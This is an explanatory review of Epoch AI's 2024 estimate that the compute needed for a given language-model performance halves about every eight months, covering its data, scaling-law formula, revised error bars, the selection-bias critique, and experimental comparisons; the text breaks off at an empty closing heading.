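# Epoch's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given language-model performance halves every eight months

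## The question, the data and the statistical model

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is any change that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. Examples are better network designs, better training procedures and, as researchers usually measure it, cleaner training text. In language modelling these changes arrived together with an enormous growth in computation, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the best language models of 2012 struggled to form coherent sentences; by 2023 there was GPT-4. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger models and datasets. Their best-known estimate is that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance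 roughly every eight months.

The nine authors worked at Epoch, at the research group MIT FutureTech and at Northeastern University. They posted a preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December. The revised version uses the same formula, but its data corrections and numbers are different.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train. Hardware progress is usually measured against Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years.

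Ho and colleagues measured progress only in pre-training, the general first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Their estimate excludes chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and other improvements made to a model after pre-training.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20, which is a loss of about 3.0, means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

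A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. Researchers can use it to express an improvement in methods as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new method achieves a loss that would otherwise have required twice the compute, "effective compute" has doubled, though the compute actually used is unchanged. Required compute therefore halves in the same time that effective compute doubles.

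### Earlier estimates from image recognition

A well-known earlier estimate, from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), also held performance fixed and measured the fall in compute. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained later architectures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy (79.1%, counting an answer as right if the true label is among the top five guesses). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute, with 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the operations per pass. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years.

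The figure is sensitive to when training stops and how the learning rate is lowered. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule by which the newer networks lowered their learning rate, which alone often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

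Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, raised a more basic objection, that the halving time depends on the performance level chosen. An old network can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so progress looks slow, but it may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. In their fitted model, the halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%, counting only the network's first guess.

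They instead collected published results at whatever scale the original researchers had used, and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Both then joined the team that applied the method to language models.

### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 language models, most of them from about 200 papers, plus 25 that they evaluated themselves. The fit required each model's perplexity score on test text, publication date, parameter count and training-set size, and about 231 models had all four.

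The scores come from three benchmarks. Penn Treebank is a long-established collection of English text. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. These tests are modest compared with the mathematics and programming problems that developers now report, but they allow comparisons over a longer period. Researchers reported perplexity on these texts for years, while a recurrent network from 2014 has no score on a modern exam. Models also tend to approach the maximum score on newer benchmarks before anyone can draw a long trend through the results. Perplexity can be used directly in a scaling law because its logarithm is the loss.

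The team left out models that look up text in an external store, models that learned from a larger "teacher" model, compressed models, and a few other kinds that they expected to scale differently. They also capped the main fit at three models per paper, because models from one paper share most of their methods and counting them all as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The paper on Meta's OPT models, for example, had supplied 14. The number of models left after the cap is unclear. According to the text, the cap removed about 50 of the 231 models, which would leave around 180, but the team reports 230 after preprocessing in its later analysis of the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models).

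For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues sorted the models by whether they had trained on the benchmark's text. About 85% had seen its training text but not its test text, as is normal, and about 2% had seen neither. The remaining 13% or so had also trained on the test text, which can make their published perplexities look better than they should. Refitting on the 85% alone gave a median halving time of 5.7 months, compared with 6.1 for the full set, so contamination does not seem to explain the result.

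Many older models made repeated passes over a small dataset, sometimes 100 to 1,000 of them, so D could count either the distinct tokens or every token processed. The paper counts distinct tokens because repetition brings diminishing returns. As a result, 6 × N × D understates the actual compute of a model that made many passes.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

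L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error from having finite data. Both shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β.

This law has no calendar in it. To add one, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D by "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

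N_eff = N × exp[α′(Y − Y₀)]

D_eff = D × exp[β′(Y − Y₀)]

A model from a later year thus behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Putting these into the scaling law gives the formula that they fitted:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × exp[−α_year(Y − Y₀)] + (B/D^β_data) × exp[−β_year(Y − Y₀)]

The exponents now have longer names to distinguish the effect of size (α_param, β_data) from the effect of time (α_year, β_year). Raising D_eff to the power β_data multiplies its growth rate, β′, by β_data, so β_year = β′ × β_data, or β′ = β_year/β_data. The same relation holds for parameters.

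The halving time follows in a few lines. Effective data has doubled after a time T_D when exp[(β_year/β_data) × T_D] = 2. Taking logarithms,

T_D = (β_data/β_year) × ln 2

and by the same steps

T_N = (α_param/α_year) × ln 2.

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, which gives

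1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every six.

Adding the two rates doesn't account for how well a developer has divided compute between parameters and data. The team therefore also calculated how far the loss falls when compute doubles and is divided optimally, and how many months of algorithmic progress would produce the same fall. In the NeurIPS version, the median was 6.1 months, the same as with the short formula.

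Most of the candidate formulas set E, a term in the Chinchilla law, to zero. Taken literally, this means that a model with enough compute could predict text perfectly, which nobody believes. The team left E out because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably and including it made little difference to the halving time (5.4 months with E, 6.1 without). When they did estimate E for the NeurIPS version, the point estimate for WikiText-2 was slightly below zero, which is impossible for a quantity of this kind.

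### How the authors chose model 7

The formula leaves open whether each benchmark should have its own constants or its own rate of progress, and whether transformers need their own exponents. Ho and colleagues wrote 15 versions and combined each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero to discourage overfitting, which gave 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each specification to every language model but one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, repeated this for each model in turn, and averaged the squared errors.

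Epoch chose model 7, in which the constants A and B differ across the three benchmarks, while the exponents and rates of progress are shared. Separate constants make sense because a typical vocabulary is about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for WikiText-103, so raw perplexities on the two are not comparable. Model 7 explained about 91% of the variance in losses that were not used to fit it.

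Model 10, which gives each benchmark its own rate of progress, had a slightly lower error than model 7, but Epoch chose model 7 because it has fewer parameters and yields a single rate. In the preprint the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.0485 against 0.0486. The gap is wider in the NeurIPS version, at about 0.042 against 0.048, but still small compared with the error of a comparable formula without algorithmic progress, which was about 0.063. The data clearly favour some kind of time trend but give much weaker evidence about which kind.

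### A worked example

The NeurIPS point estimates for model 7 show where the halving time comes from.

| Coefficient | What it measures | NeurIPS | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in using parameters | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in using data | 0.038 | 0.036 |

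For data, T_D = (0.030/0.038) × 0.693 = 0.547 years, or 6.6 months. For parameters, α_year is slightly negative, so T_N is about −58 years, which means that parameter efficiency got worse, but too slowly to matter much. The two rates add, so 1/T_C = 1.828 − 0.017 = 1.811 per year, and T_C is 0.552 years, again about 6.6 months. The paper refits the formula to 100 random resamples of the data (a bootstrap) and reports a median of 6.1 months for model 7. The preprint's coefficients give 8.7 months by the same arithmetic, and its reported median is 8.4 months.

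Doubling the data shrinks the data term by about 2.1%, and a year of progress shrinks it by about 3.7%, so a year of progress is worth about 1.8 doublings of data. The halving time is the ratio of these two small percentages, so a small error in either one changes it a lot. The 90% interval for β_data runs from 0.020 to 0.050, which corresponds to halving times of about 4.4 to 10.9 months if β_year is held fixed.

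Nearly all the measured progress is in the data term, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found that most progress on images came through better use of compute. The split between parameters and data is unreliable, because α_year and β_year moved in opposite directions when the team refitted the formula to resampled data. Fits with more progress in the parameter term had less in the data term. The sum of the two was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 refits, so there is stronger evidence that progress occurred than for how it was divided. The formula also cannot be used to distinguish a better learning algorithm from better training text, because either one lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

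The size exponents are also a reason for caution, because they imply that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found an exponent of around −0.3. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the range of their data, since about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the competing curves have similar slopes. They advise against using these coefficients to plan a training run.

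### What the formula assumes

Progress in this formula is a smooth exponential, so its rate is the same in 2017, when the transformer appeared, as in any other year. Elsewhere in the paper, Epoch adds a separate term for the transformer. Erdil and Besiroglu had also assumed a smooth exponential for images because, they explained, they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace had actually been constant.

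The statistical model also treats the quality of a language model's methods as depending only on its publication date. Two models published on the same day get the same efficiency, whether they come from a leading company or a student project. Ho himself later called this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and accepted that it could make the estimated rate too fast or too slow.

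The estimate also assumes that one scaling law fits every architecture. The Chinchilla law describes dense transformers, but 127 of the 230 models in the transformer analysis are something else, mostly recurrent networks. In model 7, a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small language model as in a huge one. Epoch also tested model 13, which gives transformers their own exponents, and model 15, which lets the exponents drift over time. Both versions of the paper say that model 7 outperforms these in cross-validation. That was true in the preprint, but in the NeurIPS version the lowest test errors are 0.0438 for model 13 and 0.0461 for model 15, against 0.0468 for model 7. These small differences don't show that model 7 is wrong, but they remove one reason for preferring a single set of exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues,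 2025) later found experimental evidence that transformers and LSTMs, the main kind of recurrent network in the dataset, scale with different exponents. If so, the compute saved depends on the size of the training run.

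## The eight-month figure and its error bars

Both versions of the paper put the halving time at about eight months, but they derive that number differently. In each version, Ho and colleagues calculated one estimate from model 7, their preferred formula, and an aggregate estimate that pools the halving times from several candidate formulas. The interval from model 7 reflects only the uncertainty in fitting that formula, whereas the aggregate interval also reflects disagreement between formulas.

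### How the numbers changed

In the March 2024 preprint, the preferred model gave a median halving time of 8.4 months. The abstract reported about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14. In the NeurIPS version, the same model formula gave 6.1 months, but the aggregate estimate hardly changed.

| Halving time in months | Preprint (95% interval) | NeurIPS (90% interval) | NeurIPS (95% interval) |
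|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Aggregate | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Headline in the abstract | 8 (5 to 14) | 8 (2 to 22) | none |

The preprint's headline interval came from the preferred model, while the NeurIPS version's comes from the aggregate. The estimate stayed at eight months after the revision because the aggregate median of 7.5 rounds up. If the team had kept using the preferred model, they would have reported six months in the new abstract, with a 90% interval of 3 to 11. Ho and colleagues still give the older range of 5 to 14 months in their announcement on Epoch's website.

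Ho and colleagues explain the revision in an appendix. They rechecked the dataset and corrected errors, which moved the results by less than the uncertainty they had already reported. They also changed how they pooled the formulas. For the preprint, they pooled the ten specifications with the best cross-validation scores. These could include the same formula several times with different regularisation strengths, and such near-copies tend to agree. For NeurIPS, they pooled 13 different formulas, each used once at its best strength. This gives a fairer picture of how much the formulas disagree, although it weights weaker and stronger predictors equally. Pooling doesn't affect any single formula's estimate, so the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months presumably came from the data corrections.

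The NeurIPS version is inconsistent about its confidence levels. The main text gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval, but an appendix gives it as a 90% interval, and the abstract also gives 90% for the rounded range. A footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same estimate without stating a level. That must be the 95% interval, because the footnote's range for the preferred model (2.4 to 14.8) nearly matches the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles given elsewhere in the paper (2.6 and 14.8). A table that Epoch AI published in 2026 still gives the 2-to-22-month range, converted to yearly factors, as a 95% interval.

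The switch from 95% to 90% intervals also makes the increase in uncertainty look smaller than it is. The preferred model's 95% interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months in the earlier version to 2.4–14.8 months in the later one, and the aggregate's widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6.

### Yearly factors and Moore's law

If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. That factor is 2.8 for a halving time of eight months, 1.5 for 22 months and 64 for two months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a 22-month halving time would have cut the compute needed about 30-fold, and a two-month halving time by a factor of more than 10^16. Ho and colleagues write that there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end of their intervals, which they report for transparency.

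The slow end of the range matters for the abstract's claim that progress was "substantially faster" than Moore's law, whose 24-month doubling time is a factor of 1.41 a year. The aggregate 90% interval has an upper limit of 22.5 months, which is faster than Moore's law but only slightly, at a factor of 1.45 a year. The 95% interval reaches 24.6 months, so it doesn't exclude Moore's law. Between 2.5% and 5% of the pooled estimates were slower than Moore's law. The preferred model's 95% interval has an upper limit of 14.8 months, well below Moore's law's 24, but relying on that result requires trusting one formula.

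### Changing the formula and the data

The team also refitted the preferred model with various changes. These are the median halving times in months:

| Change to the preferred model | Preprint | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Estimate the irreducible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Add a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Keep every model from each paper and allow for their similarity | 8.1 | 4.5 |
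| Count all tokens processed | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Count all tokens processed, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Count repeated tokens at a discount | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Count repeated tokens at a discount, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The vocabulary term accounts for tokens being harder to predict when there are more to choose from. It made little difference, probably because most models tested on the same benchmark used vocabularies of similar size. For the similarity check, the team kept all the models instead of capping them at three per paper, estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper (about 0.45), and included it in the fit. This gave an estimate of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months.

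These checks support a halving time well under a year, but the estimate is much more sensitive to how training data is defined. If D counts every token processed, instead of only distinct tokens as in the main fit, the NeurIPS median falls to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22.0. This fit leaves out around 100 models because the number of passes they made through the data is unknown. When the team included those models and assumed a single pass for each, the median fell to 1.7 months, with an interval of −7.3 to 20.2. Because the interval includes negative halving times, which would mean that later models needed more compute, this fit shows no statistically significant progress.

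Ho and colleagues distrust this count because repeating data has diminishing returns, and they suspect that assuming one pass is a poor guess. Both points are reasonable. But the same check gave 9.1 months in the preprint, where they concluded that their results were robust to the definition of data. A correction to the dataset moved it to 1.7 months, which suggests that the fit is fragile, and in the NeurIPS version they call these estimates "highly noisy".

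Another variant replaced parameters and data with a single term for total compute, and gave halving times of 1 to 5 months. The team rejected it because it implies, implausibly, that a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would do as well as a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens.

An attempt to fit only the non-transformer models failed for lack of data. The preprint's central estimate for these models was 8.8 months, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months.

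The team also let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Median progress was faster after the change for every year chosen. The difference was usually slight, but it was very pronounced for 2017. Ho and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence of a lasting acceleration, and they note that their method could easily miss a modest one.

### Comparing models directly

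All of these estimates depend on some version of the formula. A simpler method is to choose a level of performance, find later models that reached it, and see how much less compute they used. In the NeurIPS version, this gives a halving time of 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model from Nvidia, and 16.6 months for models that matched ALiBi, a transformer from 2021.

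According to the paper, both figures lie within the aggregate interval. But both are above the preferred model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. So the refits with the formula mostly give faster progress than the headline estimate, while the comparison without it gives slower progress.

The direct comparison also deserves little weight, because each trend line runs through only a handful of models from a few years and the result depends on the reference model. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 months with GPT-2 and 6.9 months with Gopher. The revised chart omits GPT-2 and Gopher, which gave the shorter halving times.

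### Inconsistent test scores

Researchers did not all measure perplexity in the same way, and some of the differences are large compared with the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some artefacts in how WikiText-103 splits words lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about the same amount. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered one recurrent network's perplexity by about 30%, or more than three years of progress at the estimated rate. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59.

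Differences like these add noise if they are random, and they bias the halving time only if they shift over time, as some probably did. Ho and colleagues think that the switch to predicting pieces of words may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models. Models also came to read longer stretches of preceding text, which makes the next token easier to predict. The team roughly estimates that this lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether to subtract this effect depends partly on how algorithmic progress is defined, because handling long texts efficiently was itself an algorithmic advance. The team also argues that changes in evaluation are unlikely to amount to 10% every year, which seems right for the whole trend, but a smaller bias is still possible.

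### Why the total is more certain than its parts

The formula has one rate of progress for parameters (α_year) and another for data (β_year). Neither was statistically significant in the preprint, where the 95% intervals were −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, both of which include zero. But the halving time for compute, which combines the two rates, was significant.

The two rates move in opposite directions from one resample to the next, so their errors partly cancel when the rates are added. Because their covariance is negative, the variance of the sum is smaller than the sum of the variances. The NeurIPS version repeats the claim that neither rate is significant at the 5% level, although its 90% interval for β_year, 0.017 to 0.082, is well above zero.

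### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the team had collected a different sample of models, but it cannot detect an error that every sample would share. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (August 2025) describes a possible error of this kind. Companies choose how much compute to use after learning how good their algorithms are, for example from small trial runs. The formula includes a model's publication date but has no variable for the quality of the company's algorithms.

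Whitfill works through a simplified case in which the model is so large that only the data term matters, and the irreducible loss is zero. Taking logarithms of the formula then gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where β is the exponent that Ho and colleagues call β_data, and ε is how far a model's methods are ahead of or behind the average for its date. The dataset contains L, D and Y, but not ε. Economists call this an omitted-variable problem.

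If ε is unrelated to D, leaving it out only adds noise. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes the lower losses from both to data, so β comes out too high. Because datasets also grew over time, the fit then attributes too little improvement to the passing years, and β_year comes out too low. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so both errors make progress look slower than it was. If companies with better methods use less data, both errors reverse and progress looks faster than it was. Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln D, provided that any negative relationship is not too strong.

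The correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a strong data-engineering team may well have both large datasets and good algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are much better than its competitor's can release the leading model with a modest dataset, and then has less reason to pay for a bigger one.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data but invented losses. The true rate of progress was 45% a year, about half of what the paper had found, which corresponds to a halving time for data of about 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality, the standard method estimated 16.5% a year (a halving time of 50 months). With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93% (9 months). That is close to the 90% implied by the preprint's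 own coefficients, so a moderate negative correlation could produce the published result even if progress were half as fast. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how widely algorithm quality is assumed to vary.

### The possible ninefold overstatement

The simulation doesn't show the direction of the bias, so Whitfill looked for a hint in controlled experiments, where researchers vary the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed, which rules out selection. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and a later reanalysis of them, put β at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the preprint. If the preprint's β is nine times too low, and β_year is about right, then β_year/β is nine times too high, and the eight-month halving time would become six years, three times slower than Moore's law. The NeurIPS value of β, 0.030, is about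 a twelfth of the experimental value.

Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values could differ for many reasons besides selection. Selection would also have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. By Whitfill's equations, models trained on ten times as much data as others from the same year would have to use methods that were, on average, about eight times less data-efficient.

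Ho and colleagues had already attributed the gap to the limited range of compute in their data. They also note that controlled experiments disagree. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.048, almost the same as the −1/20 in this paper. But if the data cannot distinguish a small exponent from a large one, the halving time is uncertain too, because the rate is calculated by dividing by the exponent.

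The irreducible loss may explain part of the gap without affecting the halving time. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent describes only the part of the loss above that floor, while model 7 sets the floor to zero. Fitting a formula without a floor to a curve that flattens towards one gives a smaller exponent. This would make loss seem less responsive to data and to time in the same proportion, so their ratio, which determines the halving time, would not change. Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor matters, because their exponents barely changed when they estimated it. That was a weak test, since their estimates were zero or below on both WikiText benchmarks.

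The ninefold figure is therefore better read as a sign of how wrong the estimate could be than as a correction to apply. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and added that Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, which had little effect on the numbers. Ho still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold each year, partly because other estimates point the same way. But most of those estimates also come from observational data, and Whitfill argues that the same bias can affect almost all of them. Whitfill proposes using either experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data from situations in which a company's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

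## How much came from scaling, the transformer and other algorithms

A halving time measures the speed of algorithmic progress. To work out how much of the improvement in language models came from better methods, Ho and colleagues had to compare that speed with the growth in training compute. They did this in two ways, and scaling accounted for the larger share in both.

### Multiplying the factors

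The first method compounds each trend from 2014, the year of the oldest model in the dataset with known training compute, to 2023. At 7.5 months per doubling, nine years gives 14.4 doublings, or a factor of about 22,000. By this estimate, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The team estimated that physical compute grew around a million-fold, based on an earlier finding by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that training compute doubled roughly every six months. Together, the two factors increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, with "slightly under two-thirds" of the increase from physical compute.

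That fraction is a share of the logarithm, since the factors multiply and their logarithms add. The logarithm (base 10) of 22,000 is 4.3 and that of a million is 6, so compute's share is 6/10.3, or 58%. But a six-month doubling time gives 18 doublings in nine years, a factor of about 260,000, which lowers the share to 56%. A chart in the same paper puts the growth in compute at 17 million-fold, for a share of 62%, which fits the wording best. The paper's values for the compute factor are inconsistent, but the share only varies between 56% and 62%.

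Algorithms' share of the progress depends much more on the halving time. With the preferred model's 6.1 months from the NeurIPS version, the algorithmic factor is about 210,000, and algorithms' share is 47% against a million-fold growth in compute. With 22.5 months, the slow end of the pooled interval, their share is only 19%. The preprint also gives an algorithmic factor of 22,000, although its pooled median of 7.8 months implies about 15,000.

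Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of 22,000×, "or even 10,000×", in their data. With a gain of 22,000×, a 2014 model would have needed 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to match a 2023 model trained with 10^18 FLOP, far more than anyone used to train a language model in 2014. The 22,000× figure is therefore an extrapolation from smaller gains over shorter periods. They add that the paper offers no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

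### Shapley values

The second method divides up the fall in loss that the fitted formula predicts between an older model and a newer one, as parameters, data and efficiency change from one model's values to the other's. The credit for each change depends on the order in which one makes them, so a Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. These are some of the results in the NeurIPS version:

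| Older model → newer model | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network → 2016 LSTM | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| 2012 recurrent network → GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| 2016 LSTM → 2018 transformer | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| 2018 transformer → GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |

In both versions, Ho and colleagues summarise the results as 60–95% for scaling and 5–40% for algorithms. The first row, with 43.8% for algorithms, falls outside that range. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the same technique on image recognition and attributed 25–70% to algorithms.

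Algorithms get a smaller share for later pairs of models. The team's preferred explanation is that spending on compute accelerated around 2018. They rejected the explanation that innovation slowed after the transformer, because their test for a change in the rate of progress found no slowdown. The Shapley values could not have revealed a slowdown anyway, because they come from model 7, which assumes the same rate of progress in every year. Under that assumption, algorithms get a small share whenever little time passes between two models or the newer one is much bigger.

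The same limitation explains the odd third row, in which more parameters account for 83% of the improvement from an LSTM to a transformer. Model 7 has no term for architecture, so the transformer is treated as a larger model published two years later, and the share attributed to algorithms is based on two years of average progress.

The two methods can disagree because they measure different things. The first compares multiples of compute over the whole period, while the second compares reductions in predicted loss for particular pairs of models, and doubling compute doesn't always reduce loss by the same amount. In the NeurIPS fit, doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term by about 5.6%, while doubling the data shrinks the data term by 2.1%. Nearly all the algorithmic progress is in the data term, so doubling effective compute through better methods tends to be credited with a smaller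 reduction in loss than doubling it through bigger models. The team calls the Shapley values illustrative, since they rest on point estimates, and says they only "weakly support" the first calculation.

### The transformer

To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a factor between 0 and 1, and fitted that factor along with the other coefficients. In the NeurIPS version, the factor lowers loss by 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. They then calculated how many times as much compute another architecture would need to reach the same loss, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. An innovation that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

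The median gain was 7.2× in the preprint, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and 9.6× in the NeurIPS version, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. A 5% reduction in loss corresponds to a compute gain this large because loss falls slowly with compute in the fitted formula. Any error in the size exponents therefore affects the estimated gain. Other candidate formulas mostly gave similar results, but three gave notably larger gains in the NeurIPS version.

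On a log scale, 9.6× is about 23% of the 22,000× total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The preprint's share was about 20%. Both figures could be too low. Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do, so tests that supply more than 1,000 tokens of preceding text might show a bigger advantage. The team did not control for text length. The transformer may also have made it easier to use large amounts of compute, in which case some of the gains attributed to scaling are due to the transformer.

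### Chinchilla scaling

The team also estimated the gain from dividing compute better between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had each used fewer than two.

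Ho and colleagues used the loss formulas from both papers to find the lowest loss each allowed for a given amount of compute, then calculated how much compute the newer rule would save. The preprint's main text gives a saving of 2× to 4×, and its appendix gives 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4× for one the size of PaLM. In the announcement on its website, Epoch AI described this as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, or one to two halvings. The NeurIPS version lowers the saving to 1.25× at GPT-2's scale and 1.6× at PaLM's. At eight months per halving, that is about three to five months of progress, but the announcement still gives the older range.

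### Experiments on individual innovations

Ho's team noted that experiments can measure individual innovations better than their formula can. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments at MIT FutureTech. Their team included Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 paper. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word positions, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of two.

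The savings also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 review of the evidence, reports that in the team's original version of November 2025, the separate gains from changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.5×, but all the changes together gave only 1.3×. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by 6.3× at the smallest scale. The team combined this with published estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 60×, far short of 22,000×.

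To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on web text. The runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with all LSTM runs below 10^17. The team subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's did. A "retro" transformer without four of the later improvements had nearly the same slope as the modern one, so those improvements seem to save a similar fraction of compute at every scale. In a revised version of the paper, the team tested LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, and several of the numbers changed:

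| Compute saved relative to an LSTM | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer at a loss of 5.3 (about 10^15 FLOP), measured | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Modern transformer at a loss of 4.4 (about 3 × 10^16 FLOP), measured | 26× | 29× |
| Transformer at 2017 compute levels, extrapolated | 91× | 77× |
| Early transformer at 2023 compute levels, extrapolated | 725× | 352× |
| All innovations at 2023 compute levels, extrapolated | 6,930× | 3,360× |

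The "early transformer" is the retro design with compute divided as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. In the original version, the 2023 total is the product of 725× for that transformer, 3.7× for the switch to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× for everything else. Extending the curves to 2025, at about 10^23 FLOP, gives a total of 21,400×. On a log scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 68% of that total, or 91% together with Chinchilla scaling.

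The gain from Chinchilla scaling is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 3.7× for 2023 and nearly 10× for 2025, while Ho's revised estimate is only 1.6×, even for a model as large as PaLM. Both calculations assume that developers had been following the older scaling rule, but Gundlach's team acknowledges that nobody knows what rule many of them followed.

### Comparing the two totals

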